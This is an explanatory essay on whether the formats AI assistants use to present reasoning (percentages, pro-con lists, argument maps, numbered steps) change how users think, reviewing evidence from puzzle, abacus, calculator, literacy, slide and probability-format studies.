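# How an AI Assistant's Reasoning Format Can Change the Way Its Users Think

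## What a reasoning format is, and four claims about its influence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to find facts and to help make up their minds. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that builds a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. The model learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought.

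A reasoning format is the form of a piece of reasoning, as distinct from its content. An assistant may reduce a question to a percentage, sort the considerations into pros and cons, map the arguments, or work through numbered steps. People who see the same format day after day may start to think in it.

The format of an answer is easy to confuse with its advice, tone or accuracy. An assistant can advise someone to take a job by giving a percentage, a list, a map or a series of steps, and it can use a warm or brisk tone with any of them. A percentage is the same format whether it rests on good data or is a wild guess. If people change their minds after consulting an assistant, the cause may therefore be the advice, the tone or the facts. An experiment on format has to keep all three fixed and change only the format.

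### One decision in four formats

Suppose a hospital in another city offers a nurse a job. It pays £6,000 a year more than her current one, but her rent would rise by £4,000 a year. The ward does the kind of work she wants. Her partner would have to find a new job, and her ill father lives near her current home. She asks an assistant whether to go, and in every version below the assistant leans towards yes.

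The assistant might answer with a percentage: "There is a 70% chance that you will be glad you moved." She can quickly see how strongly the assistant leans and compare the figure with one for staying put. But the percentage leaves out the reasons and the structure of the uncertainty. The 70% might be an average over two quite different futures, such as an 85% chance of being glad if her partner finds work and a 35% chance if he doesn't, with a 70% chance that he does. In that case, the useful advice is to find out about his job prospects before deciding, but she couldn't infer that from the single number.

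A pro-con list puts the pay and the ward on one side and the rent, the partner's job and the father on the other. Both sides are in view together, and an empty column would stand out. But each item gets one line however important it is, so a sick parent takes up as much room as the rent. The list also counts the higher pay as a pro and the higher rent as a con, although the nurse cares about the £2,000 left over. And it doesn't show that the money would look quite different if her partner were out of work.

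An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and lines running down to the claims that support or oppose it. Here "take the job" might rest on "you would be better off", which rests on the pay figure. The partner's lost income would appear below as an objection, with a reply attached to it ("employers there are hiring in his line of work"). The nurse can see which claims depend on which, and that the financial case depends heavily on one unchecked reply. An ordinary map does not show how probable each claim is or how much it matters to her. It may also leave out a vague dread of leaving, because the dread supports no particular claim.

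An assistant using numbered steps might work out the pay after rent, estimate how long the partner would need to find a job, consider how often she could visit her father, and conclude that on balance she should accept. This reasoning is easy to follow, and the subtraction is easy to check. But the steps leave out every approach the assistant did not take, such as starting from the father and asking what would have to be true for a move to be tolerable. They also reduce the hardest part, weighing these considerations, to the words "on balance".

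In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of his book on the tools people think with, Norman argued that people forget whatever a representation leaves out, or remember it but give it little weight. He also observed that people usually leave things out because nobody knows how to represent them, so an omission doesn't mean the thing matters less. He offers this as a general lesson, not an experimental result, but it gives a reason to expect the nurse's decision to depend on the layout.

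### The same problem in a different form

The nurse's four answers contain different information, so it would not be surprising if she reacted to them differently. More strikingly, cognitive scientists have found that the way information is presented matters even when the information itself is the same.

Norman's example is a game in which two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Most people find it taxing. But if the players arrange the digits in a three-by-three magic square, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. The game is then noughts and crosses, which a child can play by looking at the board. This is an example of the representational effect, in which people solve the same problem differently when it comes in a different but equivalent form.

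Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, studied the effect with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving objects of different sizes between three places. They used three objects, which can be arranged in 27 ways. A player may move only one object at a time, may move it only to a place where it will be the largest, and may pick up only the largest object at any place. Every version of the puzzle shared the same formal structure, which is the network of moves these rules allow between arrangements.

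The versions differed in which rules students had to memorise and which were built into the objects. In one version, students moved three oranges between plates and had to memorise all three rules. In the next, the objects were rings stacked on poles (the cover story called them donuts). Only the top ring can come off a pole, and the top ring was always the largest, so the rule about picking up the largest object did not need to be stated. The last version used full cups of coffee. Putting a smaller cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee, and nobody can lift a cup out from under another, so two rules were built into the cups and students had to memorise only one. Zhang and Norman grant that the spilling rule is partly social, since it relies on students knowing that a waitress should not spill coffee in front of customers.

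Eighteen undergraduates each solved all three versions, in varying order. *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment. Students took 131 seconds with the oranges, 83 with the rings and 54 with the coffee cups. The shortest solution has seven moves, but they needed 19.7 with the oranges, 14.0 with the rings and 11.4 with the cups. Errors per game fell from 1.4 to 0.61 and then 0.22, and every error broke a rule the student had memorised rather than one built into the objects. The difference between oranges and cups is statistically significant, but the one between rings and cups is not, which is unsurprising with only eighteen people.

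Zhang and Norman also looked at the students' strategies, which are more interesting than their speed for the question of formats. An efficient approach is to get the smallest object to its destination first, because that leaves an easier two-object puzzle. Students did so in 16 of 18 games with the coffee cups, compared with 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups made it visible that the smallest had to go first. They report no statistical test of these counts, so this is thin evidence that a change of form can alter the strategy as well as the effort.

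Another pair of their experiments, which varied the number of rules from one to four, supports the same conclusion. When students had to memorise all the rules, the three-rule puzzle was harder than the four-rule puzzle, at least as measured by the number of moves they made relative to the minimum. When all but one of the rules were built into the objects, solution time rose with the number of rules. Zhang and Norman's explanation is that students with a full memory could not plan and let the rules guide their moves, so an extra rule helped by narrowing the choices, whereas students with their memory free did plan, and extra rules hindered them. Moving information out of the head did not always help, though. In a further experiment, students did not do statistically significantly worse when they had to remember an arbitrary ranking of colours than when they could see a ranking by size.

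In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) used two definitions to explain why equivalent forms can demand different amounts of work. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person could infer everything in either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A list of sentences and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

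Larkin and Simon's worked example is a physics problem with three pulleys, some ropes and two weights. The solver must find how heavy one weight must be to balance the other. The solution takes seven inferences, which rely on the same laws of physics whether the problem is presented in writing or as a diagram. But each inference needs several facts together, and in the written description those facts are scattered. Larkin and Simon calculated that a simple program searching the sentences in order would have to check 138 items. In the diagram, the facts for the next inference are at the same spot or the one beside it, so almost no searching is needed. The 138 comes from a model of a problem solver, not from timing people, and a more efficient search would lower it.

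Larkin and Simon argue that a representation helps only someone who has the mental procedures for using it. In reply to physics professors who complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, they say that a diagram is largely useless to a student who cannot draw inferences from it. An argument map would likewise be of little use to a nurse who has never seen one.

In the job example, a map and a set of numbered steps could, with care, contain the same claims. By their definitions, any difference in the nurse's thinking would then be a representational effect in the strict sense. No one can reconstruct the reasons from a bare 70%, so an experiment that compares a percentage with a list changes the information as well as the form, and its result can't be attributed to form alone. The puzzle studies show that form can change how people solve a problem, but they cannot show how far this carries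 over to decisions with no seven-move solution or other right answer, such as whether the nurse should leave her father.

### With the tool and without it

The coffee cups also illustrate cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. With the cups, the students no longer had to remember and check two of the rules. Norman's everyday examples are using paper instead of memory and a calculator instead of mental arithmetic. An assistant can take over much more of the work, because it can think of the considerations, weigh them and write the justification.

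Offloading and format are separate, though they usually occur together. An assistant that replied only "take the job" would do nearly all of the nurse's thinking for her but show her almost no format. She would lose skill if she relied on it for years and became worse at making decisions. If she instead noticed herself sorting every choice into two columns, she would have picked up a format, possibly without any loss of skill.

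The Tower of Hanoi results don't show what the students did afterwards, without the cups. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people do while they use it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain when they work without it. An expert with an abacus calculates better while using it, and may or may not calculate better without it. *Coparticipando en el conocimiento* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1992), the Spanish version of the article, adds the example of a clever word processor. Students might write better with it, and they might also learn principles from it that they later apply on a very simple machine. The authors warn that researchers sometimes confuse the two kinds of effect, and that a tool can greatly improve performance without having any lasting effect.

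In their view, the outcome depends on whether the user is paying attention. They describe Learning Tool, a program in which students lay out concepts as a map and connect them. Some students think hard about how two concepts relate, while others spread the concepts over the screen and link them more or less at random. The screen may look much the same in both cases, but only the first group is doing the thinking the map is meant to support. They also cite a 1988 doctoral thesis by Rachel Mintz, who had students work with an ecological simulator. When the simulator was fully interactive, the effort students reported correlated with their results; when it was not, their initial ability was the better predictor. The finding is correlational and relies on self-reported effort, but it suggests that exposure to a format alone may have little effect.

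Another reason not to infer lasting change from an effect during use is that people are poor at applying a method learned on one form of a problem to another. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) reports that people trained on one version of the puzzle had no advantage on their first attempt at an equivalent version. The benefit appeared gradually and was clear only by the third attempt. If skills transfer this slowly between two puzzles with the same structure, it would be rash to assume that people who read an assistant's layout will start using it in their own thinking without further help.

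### The idea that users internalise the steps

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that language models are making people's writing, perspectives and reasoning more uniform. On reasoning, they mainly criticize chain of thought. They argue that it suits explicit, linear reasoning, and that its spread may discourage abstract or intuitive styles that are harder to model.

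Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) present the boldest version of the idea in the preprint of the same title. They observe that step-by-step methods now structure how models produce and explain their solutions. As people increasingly treat these methods as the correct way to reason, the methods "risk becoming internalized by users". Internalisation here means coming to do in one's own head what a tool first displayed or performed. If one model, or one family of models, keeps promoting the same structure to everybody, people could vary less in how they frame problems and compare alternatives.

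The paper presents this as a concern and does not measure whether anyone internalises a chain of thought. It lists the effect of prolonged reliance on language models on people's reasoning strategies as an open question, and reports a lack of studies that follow users over time. The evidence cited around the passage is mostly about other things. Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that people brainstorming with ChatGPT produced more ideas but less varied ones, and Kosmyna and colleagues in 2025 connected writing essays with a language model to weaker memory. These results concern the content of ideas and memory, and either could be true of people whose way of reasoning had not changed.

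The published article also contains an argument that counts against internalisation. Sourati and colleagues contrast language models, which produce the complete reasoning on the user's behalf, with schools and books, which teach frameworks that people must take in, adapt and apply for themselves. If that is right, users have less occasion to practise the steps and less reason to absorb them. They would probably become dependent on the model, while their own habits of reasoning stayed much the same. To internalise the steps, users would have to follow or redo them often enough to form a habit, and whether they do is an empirical question.

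### Four claims

The internalisation idea bundles together several claims, and a person could accept some and reject the others:

1. The format changes people's judgments while they are using the assistant.
2. The change remains when they work without it.
3. Many users of the same few assistants come to reason more alike.
4. That growing likeness is a loss.

An experiment can test the claim about judgment during use fairly directly by giving randomly chosen groups the same content in different formats and comparing what they decide. Lasting change is harder to show because it requires a later task without the assistant and a comparison with people who saw another format or none. The researcher also has to look at how people set out the problem, since a test score alone would mostly measure gains or losses in skill. If the nurse draws two columns when she chooses a mortgage a year later, that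 counts as evidence only if she wasn't already in the habit of making pro-con lists, which people used long before chatbots.

Convergence means that people differ less from one another, so a study of average performance cannot establish it. A format might change how everyone reasons but leave them as varied as before. For example, a thousand people might all write lists, with no two lists alike. Convergence can also occur without lasting change in anyone, if people consult the same assistant whenever they make a decision. Researchers have measured convergence in texts and ideas more often than in ways of reasoning.

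As for loss, Sourati and colleagues accept that too much variety hinders coordination and communication, and that some standardisation may help. If every nurse on a ward set out a difficult case in the same order, a colleague taking over could follow it more easily, but all the nurses might overlook the same thing. Deciding whether that trade-off is worthwhile requires evidence about how uniform and varied groups perform, and a view about whether variety in thinking is worth having for its own sake.

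## What earlier tools left behind in their users' thinking

AI assistants are too recent for anyone to know how decades of reading their formats will affect a person. People have lived much longer with films, abacuses, calculators and writing, and researchers have tested some users without the tool. A user may have learned to do in her head what the tool once did in front of her. She may have lost practice in a mental operation because the tool took it over. Or she may only have come to prefer a certain form. A nurse who has read hundreds of pro-con lists might find them tidy and expect them from her colleagues, yet weigh her own choices as she did before.

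Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, describes internalisation as one way in which working with a computer could have a lasting effect on the user. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that processes people first carry out openly, with one another or with tools, later become part of their private thought. An effect counts as internalisation only if the user gains a mental operation. Salomon also describes skill stretching, in which a program makes unfamiliar demands on the user's abilities.

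### Gaining an operation

A zoom shot begins with a whole scene and closes in on a detail, so the viewer can see where the detail belongs. In *Internalization of filmic schematic operations in interaction with learners' aptitudes*, Salomon (1974) tested whether children who watched zooms would learn to direct their own attention in a similar way. Two experiments, with 80 and 56 eighth-graders, used zooming. A third, with 42 ninth-graders, was about laying out solid objects, as one might unfold a cardboard box.

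Each experiment compared three conditions. Some children saw the whole operation modelled. For zooming, the camera moved from the whole picture to the detail. Others saw only the start and end of the operation, which Salomon called "short-circuiting" it. The remaining children saw no operation and had to supply it themselves.

In two of the three experiments, children who had watched the operation did better on related tasks and ability tests, which supported internalisation. In all three, children with low scores on the relevant ability gained more from modelling than those with high scores. *Media Magic* (2012), a blog summary of Salomon's later book, adds that for eighth-graders who began with low scores on a visual search task, the zoom film helped more than practising the task itself. Verbal ability was not necessary for this learning, which suggests that the children were copying a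 visual operation and not a description of it in words.

The three experiments were small. Even the largest had fewer than thirty children per condition if the groups were equal, and the main prediction failed in one experiment. The tests also closely resembled the films. Searching a picture for details after watching a camera do the same is quite different from applying a habit to schoolwork or quarrels.

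In *The use of visual media in the service of enriching mental thought*, Salomon argued that media cultivate mental skills either by activating them, so that the viewer has to do the work, or by openly supplanting them, so that the medium does it. This distinction is useful for sorting an assistant's formats. A bare "70%" gives the user a conclusion without showing how the reasons were weighed, whereas numbered steps show at least part of the weighing. By Salomon's account, a tool that does the thinking for its user might still teach her something if she can see how it does it.

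The mental abacus offers stronger evidence, because traces of the device remain in how its users calculate. An abacus represents a number by the positions of beads in columns, with one column for ones, another for tens and so on. *Early Event-Related Potential During Figure and Object Perception* (2022) describes how pupils learn to do without it in stages. They first calculate with real beads, then imagine the beads while still moving their fingers, and finally use the imagined abacus without moving their fingers.

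Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied children in India who had learned to calculate on an imagined abacus, and concluded that they held it in visual memory as a series of separate columns. Talking during calculation greatly disrupts untrained students, who rely partly on words, but has little effect on practised abacus users, who are disrupted much more by having to move their hands. Tanaka, Michimata and colleagues (2002), in *Superior digit memory of abacus experts*, scanned people's brains while they kept digits in mind. Non-experts showed more activity in areas related to verbal memory, and experts in areas related to visual and spatial memory. Abacus users therefore calculate differently from other people, in a form they took from the tool.

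People who become experts might have had unusual minds to begin with. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuo-Spatial Format* (2016) by randomly assigning 204 children at a charitable school in Vadodara, India, to two groups. For three years, one group had three hours a week of abacus training on top of the school's ordinary mathematics lessons, while the other spent the same amount of time on additional conventional mathematics.

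By the end, the abacus group was ahead in arithmetic by 0.60 standard deviations, which would put its average child above roughly 73% of the control group. Its advantage on a standardised calculation test was smaller but also grew with training. The groups did not differ reliably on a test of number fluency.

The training did not make the children better at thinking in general. After three years, they were no better than the control group at reasoning puzzles, mentally rotating shapes, or spatial working memory (keeping locations in mind for a few seconds). Their working memory seemed to grow faster in the first year, but they had not yet started the mental part of the technique, and the lead did not last.

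Other researchers are more optimistic about transfer. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, a review, reports benefits for memory and general intelligence. In *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 70 seven-year-olds to abacus training or none, and reported effects on mathematics and task switching. But the difference between the groups on the cognitive tasks did not grow over time, and it should have if the training was causing it. In *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills*, Petrova (2026) describes a recent study which found that better attention and memory partly explain why abacus pupils do well in mathematics. That finding is an association, so the pupils may have had better attention and memory before they started training.

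Wider research on cognitive training also favours the sceptics. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) conclude from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that training has no overall effect on abilities only distantly related to the trained task. They attribute apparent successes to sampling error and other artefacts. Abacus training can give a child a new way of doing sums, but there is little reason to expect it to change how she reasons about anything else.

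### Losing practice

A pocket calculator displays an answer without any working for a pupil to copy, so people usually worry about what children will stop practising. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, pooled 79 research reports. Aimee Ellington (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*, pooled 54 mostly later studies. Both analyses separate tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not, which distinguishes how well pupils perform with a calculator from how using one affects their own skills.

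Hembree and Dessart found that pupils scored much higher in both basic operations and problem solving when they could use calculators in the test. Ellington found that both improved when calculators were part of the teaching as well as the test.

Tests taken without calculators are better evidence of whether pupils lost skills. Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who had used calculators alongside traditional lessons were generally better with pencil and paper than pupils who had not. The exception was Grade 4, where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back basic skills. Ellington's results on these tests were mixed, but she found no case of calculator use hindering pupils' skills. In both analyses, calculator users also had better attitudes towards mathematics.

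The calculator results are good evidence that a tool can do the work without eroding the skill. But the pupils were still in mathematics lessons, where teachers went on explaining written methods and setting exercises in them, so the calculator only partly replaced practice. Someone who asks an assistant to weigh every difficult choice has no weekly lesson in weighing choices, so the results may not apply to her. The Grade 4 result could be a fluke, since it is one grade among many, or it could mean that a calculator does most harm while children are still consolidating the written method.

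Memory is a different case, because people can stop trying to remember something without losing the ability to do so. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The group that expected erasure recalled more of the statements, but explicitly asking people to remember them made no significant difference. In another experiment, the computer filed each statement in a named folder, and people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

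Two later replications did not confirm the result of the paper's first experiment. In the original, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of words related to computers and searching, supposedly because the questions had made them think of looking things up. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as one of 21 replications in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* and did not find the effect. Guido Hesselmann (2020) also found no conclusive evidence for it.

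The saving experiment has held up better, though people rely on a computer to store information for them only if they trust it to do so. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) give their result in their title, *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information, If the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable*.

Even where the effect is real, it comes from expecting to have the tool. In the same experiment, people who thought the computer would erase the statements remembered them better, so they could evidently memorise them when they saw a reason to. The effect is a disadvantage for someone who expects to have the file and then doesn't. Showing that searching the web weakens memory itself would take a different experiment, one that followed people for years and then gave them good reason to memorise something.

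### Lists, tables and schooling

In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), the anthropologist Jack Goody made the much larger claim that writing, and above all lists and tables, made new kinds of thinking possible. Because written words last longer than speech, people can rearrange them, compare them and notice contradictions between them. A written list has a beginning and an end, so the writer has to decide whether each item belongs on it. Someone listing fruits and vegetables separately has to decide where to put a tomato, a question that hardly matters in conversation. People also seem to feel prompted to fill a table's empty cells. Goody thought that differences in these means of recording explained much of what earlier writers had attributed to "primitive" and "advanced" minds.

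If he was right, a reasoning format can do far more than make a puzzle easier. But his evidence was largely historical, and in most societies the people who learn to write also go to school. School teaches them to sort objects into classes, answer questions with no practical purpose, and explain their answers to an adult who already knows them. Any difference between readers and non-readers could therefore come from schooling.

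The Vai people of Liberia made it possible to study the effects of literacy separately from those of schooling. They have their own script, which dates from the nineteenth century. People learn it from relatives and friends, without going to school, and use it mainly for letters and records. Some Vai read Arabic, which they learn by studying the Qur'an, and others learn English at government schools. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole compared these groups with one another and with people who could not read.

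Literacy in the Vai script brought no general improvement in classification, logical problems or abstract thinking. Schooling had the broadest effects, most consistently on people's ability to explain their answers. The Vai script helped with tasks that resembled its uses. Its readers were better at explaining a board game to someone who didn't have the game in front of them, which is much like writing a letter to a reader who can't ask questions. They were also better at understanding sentences spoken one syllable at a time, since readers of a syllable-based script put syllables together all the time. People who had studied the Qur'an did well at remembering a growing list of words in order, which resembles the way they had learned its verses.

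A defender of Goody could reply that the Vai did not use their script for the purposes most important to his argument. They had no libraries and no tradition of scholarly tables, and Scribner and Cole could not randomly assign people to learn the script. The reply is fair, but it weakens his claim. If writing changes reasoning only where people use it for classification and argument, then the change comes from repeatedly doing those things, not from the written form alone.

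Learning to read physically changes the brain. Goldstone notes in *Building Inner Tools* that a small area of the brain becomes specialised for recognising written words, although writing has probably existed for less than six thousand years, too short a time for such an area to have evolved. He takes this as an example of people building tools inside their own heads. But people who have this area could still reason in many different ways, and the Vai results suggest that they often do.

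### Slides and the preference for a form

Slide software is probably the earlier tool most like an assistant's standard layouts, since one program gives millions of people the same titles and bullet points. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the design of charts and diagrams, argued that slide software damages reasoning. He said that bullet points break an argument into fragments and leave out the links between them, that a slide holds too little information, and that nested headings impose a ranking on material that may have none.

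Tufte's best-known example comes from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers prepared slides on whether a piece of foam could have damaged its wing. The title of one slide was fairly reassuring. A low-ranking bullet point near the bottom gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches, 640 times smaller. The board that investigated the accident took up Tufte's analysis and criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers.

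The example is vivid, but it doesn't prove the argument, because the same engineers, under the same pressure, might have buried the fact on the fourth page of a memo.

In *Does a Presentation's Medium Affect Its Message?* (2017), Samuel Moulton, Selen Türkay and Stephen Kosslyn randomly assigned people to prepare a business presentation with PowerPoint, with Prezi (a program that pans and zooms across one large canvas), or with no visual aid. The presenters spoke live to other participants, who played company executives. The audiences rated PowerPoint about the same as plain speech and Prezi above both. The researchers found no evidence that the medium affected what people understood or remembered, but some evidence that it affected their conclusions about the business.

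These findings give little support to the idea that slides make an audience understand less. The hint of different conclusions is closer to Tufte's concern, but it is an effect that occurs while slides are in use. The presenters also chose what to include, so content may have varied along with form. The experiments did not examine how people who have made slides for years think when they aren't using them, which is what "cognitive style" means in its stronger sense.

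Earlier tools most clearly changed what audiences liked, and a preference can matter even if nobody's private reasoning changes. In a chapter of *Distributed cognitions*, edited by Salomon (1993), the learning researcher Roy Pea observes that people stop noticing familiar tools. A thermometer or a coordinate graph contains someone's earlier decision about how to handle a problem, but later users take that decision for granted and credit the intelligence to the person using the tool. A manager who expects every proposal as five bullet points may likewise forget that someone chose that format. Her staff will then write in bullet points whether or not they think in them, and a researcher who looked only at their documents could easily mistake compliance for a change in how they think.

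### When users took over the form

Users who did take on a tool's form usually needed a lot of practice. The children in Vadodara had more than a hundred hours of abacus instruction. In a later trial at a public school in the north-eastern United States, pupils had three 40-minute abacus lessons a week for a year and ended up no better at arithmetic than classmates who had ordinary lessons. By the end, only 21% of the first-graders could accurately read a multi-digit abacus, a skill they would need before they could calculate with one in their heads.

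Abacus pupils also perform the operation themselves from the first day. They move the beads, and later just their fingers, so they have practised the movements thousands of times by the time they stop using the abacus. A person who reads an assistant's numbered steps hasn't performed any of them. Salomon's films are an exception, since the children who gained from modelling learned by watching the camera. But a zoom is a single, simple movement that a viewer can take in whole and try immediately, while weighing a job offer against the needs of a sick father is much harder to learn by watching.

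Someone is most likely to gain from a format if she can't yet do what it displays but is able to follow it. This explains two results on starting skill that look contradictory. Weaker children gained more from Salomon's films because they lacked the operation the films showed. In Barner and colleagues' abacus trial, the extra gains in arithmetic went to children who began with better spatial working memory, while those with weaker memory did no better than the control group. The weaker group couldn't hold the image of the abacus in mind, and could remember only about two locations on average, compared with nearly four in the stronger group. A nurse who already subtracts the extra rent from the extra pay without thinking gains nothing from seeing an assistant do it.

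Finally, the later task has to resemble the one in which the person learned the form. Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa (1983) tested abacus masters who had exceptional memory for digits, and found that their memory was ordinary for letters and the names of fruit, which abacus beads can't represent. In *Becoming an Expert in Mental Abacus Operation*, Hatano (1988) called the skill routine expertise, his term for being very fast and accurate at a familiar kind of problem without necessarily being able to adapt to a new one. A user who absorbed an assistant's layout for comparing job offers might well apply it to the next job offer, but it is much less certain that she would use it to choose a school for her child or to decide whether to forgive her brother.

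## Probabilities and confidence percentages

A percentage is the most compact format an assistant can use. The nurse can raise or lower her 70% as she learns more, and compare it with a figure for staying put. If the assistant makes many such predictions, someone can check them against what happens.

A common way to check a prediction is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. One bad score proves little, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, but the average over hundreds of forecasts separates good forecasters from bad ones. Nobody could score a prediction like "you may well be happier there"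 this way, because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

A single number gives little information about the evidence behind it. The figure is 70% whether 7 out of 10 nurses who made a similar move were glad or 700 out of 1,000 were, although the larger sample deserves far more trust. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the confidence analysts have in making it, and note that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define that confidence.

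The number also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it expresses. Nobody yet knows whether the nurse will get on with colleagues she hasn't met, but she could ask whether the new hospital already plans to close the ward. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives a graver example of the second kind. American officials who estimated in 2011 the chances that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad were expressing a degree of belief in something that was already true or false. A 70% looks the same in both cases, but an inquiry could settle only the second kind of question before anyone has to act.

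### One test result in two forms

Percentages can also make a calculation much harder than it needs to be. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses the example of breast cancer screening. Among forty-year-old women who are screened, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have breast cancer?

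The standard method is Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8%

Among 1,000 such women, 10 would have cancer, and 8 of them would test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 would also test positive. So 8 of the 103 positive results, or 7.8%, would come from women with cancer. This probability is low because cancer is rare in this group, so false positives greatly outnumber true ones. The positive result still raises the woman's probability of cancer almost eightfold, and the new probability becomes the starting point for the next piece of evidence. If a second test had the same error rates, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, another positive result would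 raise her probability to about 41%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite an earlier study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer to the percentage version between 70% and 80%. They had probably confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. This mistake is harder to make with counts, because the 95 false alarms are visible.

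To test the two forms, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave fifteen problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. By this standard, 16% of answers passed when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used counts. When the problem gave the total number of positives directly, which left less to calculate, the figures were 28% and 50%. This is a clear case of the representational effect, though the question changed along with the data. The count version asked how many women out of a group had cancer, while the percentage version asked for one woman's probability.

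Counting everyone from the same starting population seems to help. In a second study, with fifteen students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replaced "the probability is 1%" with "1% of women", which sounds like a count but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and it made no difference. Later experiments have generally confirmed the advantage of counts from a single population, now usually called natural frequencies, but with lower success rates. In pooled results, only about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities.

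In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested whether people could learn to produce the helpful format themselves instead of being given it. A computer tutorial taught some people to turn percentages into counts and others to put them into Bayes' theorem. Both groups applied their method to new problems about equally well, but those who learned to build counts did better right after training and kept more of the skill in tests weeks later.

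That is good evidence that a numerical format can affect how people think, because they kept using it after the tutorial ended. But like the abacus pupils, they had practised the technique themselves, whereas someone who only reads "about 8 in every 103" in an assistant's reply has not.

### Borrowed confidence

Users might pick up an assistant's level of confidence more easily than its methods. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of people, with details such as age, occupation and years of education, and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a slider to give their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%.

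Each participant judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was a random forest, a statistical model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and it didn't converse. In the middle stage, it gave an answer and a confidence percentage for each profile, but only after the participant had recorded their own. Any change in participants' confidence therefore came from what they had seen on earlier profiles. The AI's confidence averaged 80.40%, which closely matched its accuracy of 80%. Participants were correct about 64% of the time without its help.

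Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank while people worked with the AI (d = −0.42) and was still smaller than at the start when they worked alone again (d = −0.30). The statistic d expresses the change in standard deviations, and these effects are small to medium by the usual rule of thumb. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly, so getting better at the task does not explain the change in their confidence. The effect did not differ significantly according to whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched.

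To find out whether the change did any harm, the researchers looked at calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. They sorted each person's answers into four bands by confidence. In each band they took the gap between average confidence and the proportion of right answers, and then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contained more answers:

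Expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a band, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up over all the bands. Suppose someone gives 30 answers with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right, then gives 10 answers at 95% and gets 70% right. The gaps are 10 and 25 points. Three-quarters of the first plus one-quarter of the second is just under 14 points.

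A person can have a low calibration error without having good judgment. Someone who is right 64% of the time and reports 64% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but their confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt.

Whether moving towards the AI's 80% confidence helped people depended on their own confidence and accuracy. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI but more confident than their accuracy justified. If someone is right 64% of the time, going from 72% to 78% confidence makes their calibration worse, and people in this group whose confidence was closer to the AI's did have larger calibration errors. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so they gained by moving down towards it. The other 44 were underconfident and could gain by moving up, but someone who is right 75% of the time would overshoot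 by going to 80%.
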